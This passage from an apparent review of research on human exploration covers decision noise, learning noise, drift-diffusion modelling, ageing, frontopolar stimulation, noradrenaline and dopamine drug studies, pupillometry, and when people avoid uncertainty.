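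The gap was already there in the first game each participant played, which counts against the explanation that people develop complicated strategies over many long games. In these first games, the networks predicted 82.8 percent of short-game choices and 75.3 percent of long-game choices, while the logistic model predicted 88.1 and 76.7 percent. The networks' gap was narrower because they were less accurate than the logistic model in both kinds of game and lost more accuracy in the short ones. The figures therefore don't support Luo and colleagues' view that the narrower gap is a sign the networks found some extra structure in long-game choices. With one game per person, the networks also had little data to learn from.

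Letting networks carry information over from earlier games did not remove the gap either. These networks learned to give earlier games little weight, and they still predicted choices better in short games than in long ones (78.4 versus 73.0 percent). However, they carried over information only from the instructed trials, so they would have missed a habit such as trying the other side of the screen after a disappointing free choice.

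In long games, choices became more predictable as fewer remained, as we would expect if the noise serves exploration. Players also knew more about both machines by then, so the shorter horizon may not be the only reason. The last choice in a long game was still less predictable than the single choice in a short game, even though no choices follow either one. The testing method may explain part of this difference, because the network predicted later choices from its own earlier predictions, and its errors could build up.

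The paper's title, *Random Exploration is Random*, is stronger than its conclusion. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gap "does not by itself establish irreducible stochasticity". The network's data did not include gaze, small movements, attention, arousal or boredom, so any effect of these on choices would look random. Each participant also played only about 120 games on average, which may be too few for a network to learn a complicated personal habit. Still, the results make it much less plausible that a more flexible model of the same choices and payouts would eliminate the extra noise in long games.

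Whether the noise has a hidden cause may not matter much for exploration. A choice that depends on where the player happens to look is not strictly random, but it still leads the player to try a machine for reasons unrelated to its payouts.

Animals can also become more variable when variability is rewarded. Belkaid, Bousseyrol and colleagues (2020), in *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task*, rewarded mice for sequences of choices that did not repeat. The mice could have earned more rewards by learning a suitable sequence, but their choices became more and more variable until they were close to random. Nothing about the rewards was random, so this variability didn't simply reflect randomness in the mice's surroundings.

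### Noise in learning and noise in choosing

The formulas for softmax and the Horizon Task put all the randomness in the final step, when the player compares the options. But randomness can enter earlier, while the player is working out what each option is worth. Suppose a player expects 50 points from an arm, receives 70, and learns by moving halfway towards each new payout. The player should now expect 60, but learning noise, which is imprecision in this update, might make the estimate 56 or 65. The player could then choose the wrong arm while trying to choose the best one. An observer who calculates the exact estimate of 60 would mistake that error for exploration.

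Researchers can look for learning noise by showing players what both options would have paid on every trial. Players then learn the same amount whichever option they choose, so they have no reason to explore. People still don't always choose the option that the best estimates favor. In bandit tasks with changing payoffs, learning noise seems to produce most of the choices that look exploratory.

Lee, Rouault and Wyart (2023), in *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty*, estimated both kinds of noise in the same players. They recruited two groups of 200 adults, of whom 154 and 142 remained after exclusions. The players chose between two options in three versions of a bandit task: one with stable average payoffs, one with stable averages but more variable payouts, and one with averages that changed over time. Their model included a softmax temperature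 for noise in choosing and a separate term for noise in learning, which grew with the size of the surprise. In the example above, a payout of 70 would therefore cause larger errors than a payout of 55. The model needed both terms to fit the choices in all three versions.

Players with more of either kind of noise tended to choose the better option less often, but the two kinds differed in how they related to switching. Players with a higher temperature switched between options much more (a correlation of 0.71), while players with more learning noise switched slightly less (−0.14). This makes sense if errors in learning last. Someone who has overestimated an option may keep choosing it for several trials, whereas noise in choosing starts afresh on each trial.

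When the average payouts began to change, players chose more variably but learned more precisely. More variable choices are useful because an option that was worse earlier may have improved, and more precise learning is useful because each new payout reveals more about the present. The size of one adjustment did not predict the size of the other, so players seem to control the two separately. If learning noise were the whole explanation for random exploration, more precise learning should have made choices less variable.

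In the Horizon Task, players' choices are noisier in long games than in short ones. Learning noise could explain this only if players processed the instructed payouts less carefully when they knew that more choices were coming. If they averaged the payouts equally badly in short and long games, the error would cancel out when the two are compared.

### How a decision builds up over time

The time people take to choose gives another clue to where the noise comes from. Feng and colleagues analysed response times with a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. The evidence starts near zero and moves up or down from moment to moment until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for the left machine and one for the right. The player chooses the machine whose boundary it reaches.

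The drift rate is the average speed at which the evidence moves towards one of the boundaries. It is higher when the difference in value is larger and when the player is more sensitive to it. Random fluctuations push the evidence back and forth around this average path. The threshold is the distance from the starting point to either boundary, which represents how much evidence the player needs before choosing. If the threshold is low, a short run of fluctuations can carry the evidence to the wrong boundary. Raising it gives the fluctuations more time to cancel out, so the choice is slower but more reliable.

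In the simplest case, without a bonus for information or a bias towards either side, let ΔR be the lead of one machine in average points, s the amount of drift per point of that lead, and b the threshold. The size of the fluctuations is fixed at 1, so s is a signal-to-noise ratio. The chance of choosing the machine that is ahead is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2·b·s·ΔR))

This is the logistic model of the Horizon Task again, with decision noise

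d = 1 / (2·b·s)

Halving either the signal-to-noise ratio or the threshold doubles d, so the choices alone can't tell us which has changed. The average decision time, leaving out the time needed to see the screen and press a key, is

(b/μ)·tanh(b·μ), where the drift rate μ = s·ΔR

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The table uses illustrative values for a machine that is 8 points ahead.

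| Case | Drift rate | Threshold | Chooses the machine ahead | Decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Half the signal-to-noise ratio | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| Half the threshold | 1 | 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 s |

Both changes make the choices equally random, but a weaker signal makes the player slower and a lower threshold makes the player faster.

Feng and colleagues fitted a fuller version of the model to the first free choices of 46 people who had played the Horizon Task. For most differences in average payout, people took longer to choose in long games, which suggests a weaker signal. In the fitted model, the signal-to-noise ratio in long games was about 65 percent of its value in short games, and the threshold was about 93 percent. By the formula for d, the lower ratio would raise decision noise by 55 percent and the lower threshold by only 7 percent.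 Most of the increase therefore came from the payouts influencing the decision less.

The match with the earlier measure is only approximate. Together, the two changes would make decision noise about 1.7 times as large in long games. The logistic model, fitted to choices alone, gave a ratio of about 2.2 in 1-3 games and 2.3 in 2-2 games.

Response times can't show whether the signal became weaker or the fluctuations became stronger, because only their ratio affects behaviour. If points have half as much influence on decisions in long games, and both kinds of noise stay the same, a lead of 10 points counts for as much as a lead of 5 does in short games. Measured in points, the deterministic and random parts of the noise then both double. If only the random fluctuations increased, the deterministic part would stay the same. In Wang and Wilson's repeated games, the two parts grew in similar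 proportions, so they favour the explanation that the reward signal weakened. However, their estimate of the deterministic part is rough, and brain recordings would be a more direct test.

A weaker reward signal would also affect the measure of directed exploration. The information bonus is measured in points, so if each point counts for half as much, the bonus doubles even if information is no more attractive. Some of the rise in the bonus in long games could therefore be a side effect of random exploration. This can't explain the whole rise, because Feng and colleagues estimated the effects of information and reward on the drift rate separately, and found that the effect of information was stronger in long games.

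It is less clear why points would count for less in long games. People may deliberately give them less weight when exploring is useful. Or the noise may arise because the problem is harder. Wang and Wilson point out that the best choice is much harder to work out when six choices remain, so people probably make larger errors. Feng and colleagues suggest that the evidence in their model could be imagined futures, such as what might happen if the player tried the other machine first. If so, people may explore partly because they can't calculate the best choice accurately, and the errors happen to be useful.

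### Why older adults choose less randomly

The threshold changed little in Feng and colleagues' participants, but it can make a larger difference between groups. Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, gave the Horizon Task to 157 older and 141 younger adults. Decision noise was similar in the two groups in short games. It rose in both groups in long games, but less in the older adults.

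The older adults had a higher threshold than the younger adults in both short and long games, and only the younger adults lowered theirs in long games. Phelps and colleagues calculated that if the older adults kept their own signal-to-noise ratio but had the younger adults' threshold, their decision noise would be 18.5 percent higher in short games and 29.4 percent higher in long ones. So a group can choose less randomly because its members wait for more evidence, even if they respond no more strongly to the payouts.

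In short games, the payouts had less influence on the older adults' decisions than on the younger adults'. This weaker signal should have made the older adults' choices noisier, but their higher threshold compensated for it. In long games, the two groups' signal-to-noise ratios were similar because the younger adults' ratio had fallen further. The older adults' higher threshold may be a useful adaptation, or it may reflect a general preference for accuracy over speed. Across individuals, however, the people with the weakest signals did not reliably have the highest thresholds.

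Phelps and colleagues emphasise the higher threshold in explaining reduced random exploration, but it can't be the whole explanation. By the formula for d, raising the threshold by the same percentage in both kinds of game lowers the noise in both and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. To explain why noise rose proportionally less in the older adults, we also need to consider that their threshold and signal-to-noise ratio changed less with the horizon. Their threshold did not fall, and their signal-to-noise ratio fell only a little.

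The older adults, who chose less randomly, picked the truly better machine more often than the younger adults on the first two free choices of long games, and about equally often after that. By this measure, the younger adults' extra variability made them less accurate early on and gave them no visible advantage later. That fits the earlier finding that people choose more randomly in this task than an ideal player would.

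## Do the two depend on different parts of the brain?

If directed and random exploration come from separate systems in the brain, researchers should be able to change one without changing the other. They have tried this with magnetic stimulation and drugs, and have looked for separate signals in brain scans, genes and pupil size. Stimulation gives the most direct evidence because experimenters choose where to disturb the brain. Drugs can show that a brain chemical affects exploration, but not where it does so, and it's unclear from scans whether the activity they locate contributes to exploration or only accompanies it.

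### Disturbing the front of the brain

The frontopolar cortex is the frontmost part of the brain, just behind the forehead. Earlier brain scans had linked it to exploration, but mostly in tasks where the less-known options also tended to look worse, so the link could have been with either directed or random exploration. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) temporarily disrupted this region on the right side and then gave people the Horizon Task, which separates the two.

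The researchers held a magnetic coil against each participant's head and delivered 600 pulses in 40 seconds. This pattern can make the cortex underneath less excitable for up to 50 minutes. The participants then played 160 games, which took about 43 minutes on average. In a control session, held at least five days apart from this one, the same people received the pulses at the top of the head. Twenty-five people provided usable data from both sessions.

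After frontal stimulation, participants chose the less-sampled machine less often in long games, but not in short ones. In the fitted model, their information bonus in long games was about 4.8 points lower than after control stimulation. Their decision noise was about the same in both sessions, and how often they chose the worse-looking machine in 2-2 games did not change reliably.

This pattern is hard to explain as a side effect of how people responded to the points. If stimulation had made people give the points more weight, both the bonus and the noise would have fallen. Only the bonus fell, so stimulation seems to have reduced the influence of information itself on their choices.

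The result is less secure than the paper's title implies. Stimulation reduced the rise in the bonus from short to long games by about 3.1 points, with a 94 percent probability under the model that the reduction was real. The researchers planned for 16 participants and recruited more after reviewers asked, which can raise the chance of a false positive. They compared each kind of exploration with its own control level, but did not test whether stimulation affected directed exploration more than random exploration. With 25 people, they could easily have missed a moderate change in random exploration.

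The location is uncertain too. Magnetic pulses spread into neighbouring areas, including parts of the prefrontal cortex that other studies have linked to exploration, and can change activity in distant regions connected to the target. Zajkowski and colleagues therefore conclude that the two kinds of exploration rely on at least partly different systems, but they do not claim to have found exactly where those systems are.

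### Brain signals for relative and total uncertainty

Tomov and colleagues scanned 31 people with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen, as they chose between safe and risky arms. They examined two places on the right side of the brain that Badre and colleagues had already linked to uncertainty. One was in the rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, roughly the same region as the frontopolar cortex. The other was in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher and further back.

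Activity in the rostrolateral spot followed relative uncertainty, which drives directed exploration in Gershman's model, while activity in the dorsolateral spot followed total uncertainty, which drives random exploration. Neither spot's activity followed the other kind of uncertainty. The difference between the two effects was clear in the rostrolateral spot (p = 0.006) but fell short of the usual significance threshold in the dorsolateral spot (p = 0.09). When the researchers searched the whole brain instead of only the spots chosen in advance, the rostrolateral signal did not survive correction for testing so many locations. Signals of total uncertainty did survive, but they appeared in many regions, including the insula, the parietal lobe and the thalamus.

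A brain signal may accompany a choice without influencing it, so Tomov and colleagues also tested whether these signals helped to predict what people chose. Their model calculates how uncertain an ideal learner would be on each trial, but a distracted or forgetful participant may feel more or less certain than that. If a region's activity reflects the participant's own uncertainty, adding an estimate based on that activity should improve the model's predictions. The table shows how well the model fits the choices, with lower scores indicating a better fit.

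| Estimate added to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 6,410 |
| Relative uncertainty, from the rostrolateral spot | 6,407 |
| Total uncertainty, from the rostrolateral spot | 6,421 |
| Relative uncertainty, from the dorsolateral spot | 6,419 |
| Total uncertainty, from the dorsolateral spot | 6,359 |

Each region improved the predictions only through the kind of uncertainty it was thought to carry. But the rostrolateral region improved them by only 3 points, compared with 51 for the dorsolateral region. The scans therefore give better evidence for a signal behind random exploration than for one behind directed exploration. In the stimulation study, however, only directed exploration was affected.

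The stimulation site was also farther from the spots found in the scans than one would expect from the region's shared name. By the published coordinates, Zajkowski and colleagues aimed their coil at a point about 24 millimetres from the centre of the spot for relative uncertainty and about 28 millimetres from the centre of the spot for total uncertainty, so it was only slightly closer to the first. They could not aim lower without placing the coil uncomfortably close to the participants' eyes.

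The motor cortex, which controls movement, may combine the two kinds of uncertainty. In the left motor cortex, activity was highest when the terms of Gershman's equation nearly cancelled out, making the choice hard. Hard choices also take longer, and the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for response time. They argue that we should expect this if evidence builds up there until it triggers a response, as in the drift-diffusion account. However, a region that is simply active for as long as a person prepares to press a button would produce the same result.

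### Noradrenaline and decision noise

Random exploration might depend less on one region than on a chemical that affects the whole cortex. The main candidate is noradrenaline (norepinephrine), which comes largely from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem. According to adaptive gain theory, short bursts of activity in these cells help people concentrate on their current task, while a high steady level of activity makes behaviour more variable and encourages people to try something else. A drug that raised the steady level far enough should therefore increase random exploration.

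*The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* tested this with atomoxetine, a treatment for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that slows the removal of noradrenaline after cells release it. Twenty-two students took the drug in one session and a placebo in another, a week apart, and neither they nor the researchers knew which was which. About three hours after taking each pill, the students played a version of the Horizon Task with one, six or eleven free choices.

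Atomoxetine changed random exploration, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Averaged over 1-3 and 2-2 games, decision noise after the placebo rose from 4.7 points with one choice to 8.1 with six and 9.6 with eleven. After atomoxetine, it rose only from 5.3 to 7.4 and 7.9. The information bonus grew with the horizon as usual, and the drug had no detectable effect on it.

The effect was also uneven. In 2-2 games with six choices, noise rose slightly more after atomoxetine than after the placebo (by 2.8 points compared with 2.2). Part of the overall effect came from noisier choices in one-choice games, which reduce the measured rise even if nothing changes in the six-choice games.

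The researchers offer several explanations. Noradrenaline may reduce noise, contrary to the theory. The students had already done a brain scan and another demanding task that day, so they may have been tired and low in noradrenaline, and the drug may have brought them up to the level at which people concentrate best. The drug may also have strengthened the short bursts of noradrenaline rather than its steady level. The response times fit this last idea better than the original prediction, because a high steady level should have made responses slower and more variable, and they were neither. Atomoxetine also raises dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, so noradrenaline may not cause the whole effect.

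An earlier trial by Jepma and colleagues with reboxetine, another drug that slows the removal of noradrenaline, found no effect on exploration. It used a four-option task that did not separate value from information, and it gave the drug and the placebo to different people, so it was less likely to detect a change.

### Choosing an option that looks bad

The Horizon Task has only two options, so it is hard to tell which kind of randomness a drug has changed. A player who picks the worse-looking machine may have compared the two imprecisely or may have ignored what they knew about both. The second case is value-free random exploration, as when the epsilon-greedy rule occasionally picks an option at random. Dubois, Habicht and colleagues (2021), in *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics*, designed a task with three options to detect it.

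Players pick apples from trees, and larger apples earn more. Each round offers three of the four kinds of tree below. The apples already picked stay on the screen, so players do not have to remember them. As in the Horizon Task, players know whether they have one pick or six.

| Kind of tree | Apples already shown | Average size | Why a player might pick it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 3 | Ordinary | Its apples look best |
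| Less known | 1 | Ordinary | It looks best, or another apple would be informative |
| New | 0 | Ordinary | The player has seen nothing from it |
| Low-value | 1 | Low | Few reasons other than chance |

The low-value tree is the main test. Suppose the player has seen three apples of size 6 from the well-known tree, one of size 6 from the less-known tree, and one of size 4 from the low-value tree. Individual apples vary around their tree's average with a standard deviation of about 0.9. A player who starts without expectations and uses Thompson sampling would pick the low-value tree only about 1 percent of the time. An information bonus wouldn't favour it either, because the less-known tree is just as uncertain and looks better. But if the player chooses by lottery 12 percent of the time, the lottery alone gives each of the three trees 4 percent of the choices, however bad it looks.

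Every set of trees appears twice, which provides a second test. A player who always follows the same rule will choose the same tree both times, while one who chooses entirely at random will do so only a third of the time. This test is less specific, because Thompson sampling and softmax also make choices inconsistent.

Dubois and colleagues divided 60 people into three groups. One took propranolol, which blocks a type of noradrenaline receptor; another took amisulpride, which blocks a type of dopamine receptor; and the third took a placebo. The propranolol group picked the low-value tree less often than the placebo group, by about 0.65 standard deviations, and repeated their choices more often, by about 0.8 standard deviations. They picked new trees about as often as the other groups. The best-fitting model combined Thompson sampling with a bonus for new trees and an epsilon-greedy lottery,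 and in this model the propranolol group had a lower ε. Amisulpride had no clear effect on any of these measures.

Picks from the low-value tree may just be mistakes. Propranolol's effect on these picks did not differ reliably between long and short games, so the drug may have made people more careful in general. But Dubois and colleagues point out that people picked the low-value tree more often in long games and did not respond unusually fast when they did. The difference between long and short games was only just significant in their sample (p = 0.049), but it was much clearer in a later experiment with 580 people.

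*Value-free random exploration is linked to impulsivity* (Dubois and Hauser, 2022) gave the same task to participants online, with hypotheses and analyses set out in advance. People picked the low-value tree in 3.9 percent of short games and on the first pick of 5.0 percent of long ones. The average ε, the share of choices made at random regardless of value, rose from 0.099 in short games to 0.134 in long ones, so each tree on the screen received about 3.3 and 4.5 percent of all choices through random picks alone. Value-free random exploration therefore seems to be real and to increase when exploring is useful, but it accounts for only a small share of people's choices.

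As predicted, people with a higher ε also tended to describe themselves as more impulsive (a correlation of 0.17) and to report more symptoms of ADHD (0.16). Both correlations fell to about 0.12 after the researchers adjusted for age and IQ, so each measure accounts for between 1 and 2 percent of the differences in ε between people. The link was strongest for acting without thinking. It was weak for difficulty paying attention and was no longer reliable after the adjustments, which makes it less likely that impulsive people had a higher ε just because they weren't looking at the screen. Impulsivity had no reliable relationship with the bonus for new trees or with the part of the model that represents uncertainty.

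Impulsive people had a higher ε in both short and long games. They seem to choose without regard to value more often, whether or not they can use what they learn. They don't seem to respond more strongly to an opportunity to explore.

The drug results are difficult to combine because atomoxetine raises noradrenaline and propranolol blocks some of its effects, yet both made choices less random. Adaptive gain theory predicts that people concentrate best at intermediate noradrenaline levels, so atomoxetine could help someone who starts too low and propranolol someone who starts too high. But because the theory can explain both results after the fact, neither result supports it much. The two drugs may also have affected different things, since the atomoxetine study measured decision noise in general and the propranolol study measured choices that ignored value.

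In animals, more noradrenaline has led to more random behaviour. When rats played against a computer that was good at predicting them, they gave up their usual patterns and responded almost at random. Increasing the release of noradrenaline in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the midline of the brain, encouraged this behaviour, and suppressing the release counteracted it.

Cremer, Kalbe and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff*, gave people propranolol and amisulpride at the same doses as Dubois and colleagues, but used a foraging task. Participants had to decide when to leave a source of rewards that was running out. Propranolol seems to have made choices noisier in this task. Noradrenaline probably affects how variable people's choices are, but nobody can yet predict whether a given drug will increase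 or decrease that variability.

### Dopamine and the information bonus

Dopamine is more strongly linked to directed exploration, although its effect may depend on where in the brain it acts. In *Dopaminergic modulation of the exploration/exploitation trade-off in human decision-making*, 31 men each played a restless bandit on L-dopa (which the body converts into dopamine), on haloperidol (which blocks a type of dopamine receptor), and on a placebo. Their directed exploration fell on L-dopa.

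L-dopa also weakened signals of overall uncertainty in the insula and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. These weaker signals went with less directed exploration, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea that relative uncertainty drives only directed exploration and total uncertainty drives only random exploration.

Losing dopamine seems to have the opposite effect. *Dopamine depletion in Parkinson's increases directed but not random exploration* reports this in people with Parkinson's disease, which destroys cells that produce dopamine. But Frank and colleagues, whose work the atomoxetine study reviews, found more directed exploration after giving people a drug that blocks COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. That drug should raise dopamine, as L-dopa does.

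One possible explanation is that dopamine in the prefrontal cortex encourages directed exploration, while dopamine in the striatum, a structure deep in the brain important for learning from reward, discourages it. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras found some support for this when they compared 116 participants' choices with their variants of two genes. The participants came from openSNP, a database where people publish their consumer genetic test results.

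The first gene affects the COMT enzyme. Carriers of a variant associated with more prefrontal dopamine leaned more strongly towards the risky arm, as directed exploration predicts. Their choices were also more variable, regardless of how uncertain the arms were. The second gene, DARPP-32, affects cells in the striatum that respond to dopamine. People with two copies of the variant associated with stronger dopamine signalling leaned less towards the risky arm. This difference appeared when the researchers compared the types of trial, but not when they used the uncertainty calculated for each choice.

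The second gene was also associated with random exploration. People with two copies of the variant chose more consistently, mainly when both arms were safe. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras describe this as reduced random exploration. In their equation, however, the term that divides the difference in value by total uncertainty had a larger weight for these people. This means that the variability of their choices changed more with total uncertainty, which is how the equation defines random exploration.

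These genetic results are the weakest evidence in this area. They come from a candidate-gene study, in which researchers choose one or two genes in advance and compare people who carry different variants. Many such findings in psychology have not held up in larger samples, because a single variant usually has a very small effect on behaviour. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras warn that their sample is small by the standards of behavioural genetics and that the results need replication. One of the two groups in the COMT comparison had only 27 people.

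Studies of drugs that block dopamine receptors have had mixed results. In *Dopamine blockade impairs the exploration-exploitation trade-off in rats*, Cinotti, Fresno and colleagues (2019) found that blocking these receptors greatly increased random choices in rats. Dubois and colleagues found that the dopamine blocker amisulpride had no clear effect on exploration in the people they tested.

### What pupils add

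Pupils widen when the locus coeruleus is more active, so researchers use pupil size as an indirect sign of noradrenaline. The measure is imprecise because pupils also respond to light, effort and other brain chemicals. Jepma and Nieuwenhuis found that people's pupils were larger before exploratory choices in a four-option task. Across people, pupil size was related to how variable their choices were, but not to their information bonus. However, most participants avoided uncertain options, and the task did not separate value from information.

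In *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors*, Barkay, Gabay and Hertz (2026) recorded the pupils of 35 people during 320 games of the Horizon Task. Pupils were slightly larger when people chose the lower-value machine than when they chose the higher-value one, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.086). When people chose the higher-value machine, their pupils were larger in short games and when the two machines were close in value. Barkay and colleagues suggest that pupil size reflects how much effort a decision is worth, which would be more in short games because a mistake can't be corrected later.

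They found no such effects when people chose the lower-value machine, and conclude that the horizon affects pupil size only in exploitative choices. The estimated effect of the horizon was −5.6 (standard error 2.5) for choices of the higher-value machine and −3.1 (standard error 3.4) for choices of the lower-value one. The difference between these estimates could easily be due to chance, so it isn't good evidence that the effect is limited to exploitative choices.

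The study also provides little evidence on whether the two kinds of exploration are separate. Barkay and colleagues count any choice of the lower-value machine as exploration, and call it directed in long games and random in short ones, but in the usual analysis both kinds increase in long games. They cite a more direct test, *Pupil size encodes uncertainty during exploration* (2023) by Fan, Burke and others, which found that larger pupils before a choice were associated with higher total uncertainty and more random exploration.

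### Separate systems or one decision?

Together, the stimulation and atomoxetine studies provide the best argument for separate systems. In the same task, stimulation changed directed exploration without a detectable change in random exploration, and atomoxetine did the reverse. The stimulation result alone could mean that directed exploration is easier to disrupt because it requires more thought, but the atomoxetine result counts against that explanation. However, the two results come from different groups of 25 and 22 people, and one of them contradicted the prediction the researchers set out to test.

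Even if directed and random exploration reliably depended on different parts of the brain, that wouldn't mean the brain has two complete systems for exploring. In Gershman's equation, value and both kinds of uncertainty contribute to a single sum that determines the choice. Damage to the part of the brain that supplies relative uncertainty would reduce directed exploration and leave random exploration unchanged, even though there is only one decision. The drift-diffusion account gives the same result, because information and reward affect the build-up of evidence separately.

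People who show more of one kind of exploration also tend to show more of the other. Zajkowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.29 between the two among 277 people who had played the Horizon Task. They suggest that separate systems may carry out the two kinds of exploration, while a common drive to explore sets the level of both. Part of the correlation could have a simpler cause, because giving less weight to points in long games raises both measures.

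The evidence best fits the view that directed and random exploration are partly separate inputs to a shared decision. The front of the brain seems to contribute more to directed than to random exploration, as we might expect if judging the value of information requires thinking about future choices. The case for a separate source of random exploration is weaker. No stimulation study has yet changed random exploration alone by disturbing one region, and there may be no such region, because imprecision at any stage of a decision can make choices more variable. Different kinds of randomness may also have different causes, which could partly explain why the noradrenaline studies disagree.

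Tomov and colleagues propose disturbing the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with stimulation, which would help to answer the question. If the total-uncertainty signal there drives random exploration, people's choices should depend less on total uncertainty after the stimulation, while their preference for the less-known option stays the same. The test would be most informative if the same people also received frontopolar stimulation in another session, so that researchers could compare the two effects. If stimulation at either site changed both kinds of exploration by similar amounts, the case for separate inputs would be much weaker.

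## When do people avoid the unknown instead of seeking it?

Most models of directed exploration give each person one information bonus, or one for short games and another for long ones. In some experiments, though, the bonus is close to zero, meaning people ignore how much they know about each option, or negative, meaning they prefer the option they know better. Paunov, L'Hôtellier and colleagues, in *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, describe this whole range of results in noisy and changing tasks.

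People sometimes avoid the unknown because they have few choices left to make and would gain little from new information. The unknown may also be dangerous, and *Do not Bet on the Unknown Versus Try to Find Out More* suggests that people weigh this possibility against their wish to learn. To find out whether people have any other reason to avoid uncertainty, researchers need a task in which exploring is safe and doesn't reduce the reward participants earn.

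### Exploring without rewards

In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, Abir, Shadlen and Shohamy (2026) designed such a task and analysed the choices of 194 people who played it online. The screen showed four tables, each with two decks of cards. The cards came in two colours, such as orange and blue, and players had to learn which deck on each table had more orange cards. On every trial the computer offered two of the tables, and the player chose one and turned over a card from one of its decks.

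Players earned nothing from the cards while exploring, so their only reason to prefer one table to another was to learn. After at least ten trials, at a point players couldn't predict, the exploration ended and a test began. One colour became valuable, and players received 25 cents for each table where they picked the deck with more of it.

Abir and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy. If a player thinks there is a probability p that the left deck has more orange cards, the entropy for that table is

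H = −p·ln(p) − (1 − p)·ln(1 − p)

H is 0 when the player is certain and 0.69 when both decks seem equally likely. When the player thinks one deck is 74 percent likely, H is 0.57. The total uncertainty of a choice is the sum of H for the two tables on offer, so it can't exceed 1.39.

In most choices, people picked the table they were more uncertain about. This rule predicted their behaviour better than picking the table where the next card should reduce uncertainty most, or the table with the fewest cards seen so far. In fact, people tended to choose tables from which they had already seen more cards. When two decks have similar proportions of orange, people remain uncertain after many cards and keep going back.

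When total uncertainty rose above about 1.28, the preference reversed and people chose the table they knew more about. This happened in about 22 percent of trials. A total of 1.28 is close to the maximum, so people knew very little about either table. If they knew nothing about one, they could be at most about 73 percent sure about the other. They were therefore building on a faint impression of one table instead of starting from nothing with the other.

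Gershman's equation doesn't predict this reversal, because its weight on relative uncertainty, w₂, is the same at every level of total uncertainty. To describe these players, w₂ would have to change from positive to negative as total uncertainty increased.

### Is limited mental capacity the reason?

Abir and colleagues think people avoid uncertainty to save mental effort. Someone who always moves to the least-known table has to remember a few separate cards from each of several tables. Staying with one table for a while may let them form a general impression of it, which is easier to remember.

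The people who sought uncertainty most strongly below the threshold also tended to avoid it most strongly above the threshold (a correlation of 0.43), and they did better in the test, so avoidance was not simply a sign of poor play. When people hadn't visited the tables on offer for many trials, and had probably forgotten some of the cards, their choices became more random, but they did not switch from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it.

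The evidence that avoidance saves effort is indirect. Choices with high total uncertainty are harder, so response times can't show whether avoiding the less-known table made those choices easier. Abir and colleagues instead looked at a related habit, choosing the same table as last time. People made these repeat choices faster, and those who repeated their choices more often also avoided uncertainty more.

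Whether avoidance impaired learning depends on the comparison. The paper's summary says it did not, but among people who were equally inclined to seek uncertainty below the threshold, those who avoided it more above the threshold did worse in the test. Avoidance therefore seems to have a downside, though it may still be worthwhile if it saves enough effort.

If limited capacity does reduce the information bonus, making a task more demanding should reduce it further. Brown, Hallquist and colleagues (2022) tested this with 95 students in *Humans adaptively resolve the explore-exploit dilemma under cognitive constraints*. The students chose among four or eight segments of a wheel, each with its own fixed probability of paying out. Past outcomes stayed on the screen in half of the games, and the students had to remember them in the other half. As in the Horizon Task, the experimenters controlled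 the early choices and analysed the first free one. Thirty free choices remained at that point, so the students had plenty of time to use new information.

With four segments and the outcomes on display, the estimated bonus was positive, at about 2.5 on the model's scale. It fell by 2.8 when the outcomes were hidden, which would put it slightly below zero, and by 3.9 when there were eight segments, which would put it clearly below zero. When the outcomes were hidden, people chose untried segments less often and more often chose segments that had always paid out. If the extra demands had only confused them, their choices should have moved closer to chance. Their choices may also have become a little noisier, but the evidence for this was weaker.

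The result for eight segments is harder to interpret, because trying every option takes more choices when there are more of them. In simulations of this task, players with a strongly negative bonus earned the most, even with four segments. People may therefore have had good reason to explore less, whatever their mental capacity. Hiding the outcomes is a cleaner test because a player with a perfect memory would choose the same way whether or not the outcomes were on the screen. The fall in the bonus was somewhat less certain in that case, with a probability of 95.5 percent under the model, just short of the 97.5 percent that Brown and colleagues required.

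Time pressure has a similar but milder effect. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty*, Wu, Schulz and colleagues (2022) had 99 people play a four-option bandit task. In some rounds they could take as long as they liked, and in others they earned nothing unless they chose within 400 milliseconds. The weight on uncertainty, which plays the role of w in the UCB formula, was 0.26 without the time limit and 0.16 with it. An option whose σ was 6 points larger than another's therefore received an uncertainty bonus that was larger by about 1.6 points in unlimited rounds and about 1.0 in limited ones.

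People under time pressure also repeated their choices more and responded less to differences in value. With unlimited time, they tended to pick relatively uncertain options around the third trial of a round, but this early exploration almost disappeared under time pressure. People took longer to choose uncertain options, which fits the idea that taking uncertainty into account takes time.

Both experiments suggest that people need spare mental capacity to seek information. They give less support to the idea that lacking capacity makes people avoid it, because the bonus fell only to about zero when people had to rely on memory and stayed positive under time pressure. Neither experiment tested whether the extra demands matter most when total uncertainty is high, as Abir and colleagues' explanation implies. Adding a memory burden to their card task would test this. If the explanation is right,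 the reversal should begin at a lower level of total uncertainty.

In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) modelled limited capacity by restricting how complicated a player's strategy could be. Their models captured human exploration better than softmax, UCB and Thompson sampling did. Tightening the limit reproduced the behaviour of people with brain lesions, and relaxing it matched the changes seen during adolescence.

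### New is not the same as uncertain

In most experiments, the newest option is also the one whose payoff is least certain, just as a new restaurant is unfamiliar and its food is unknown. People who choose the newest option may want information about its payoff, or they may simply be attracted to something they haven't seen before. Either motive could explain why people choose the new tree in Dubois and colleagues' apple-picking task.

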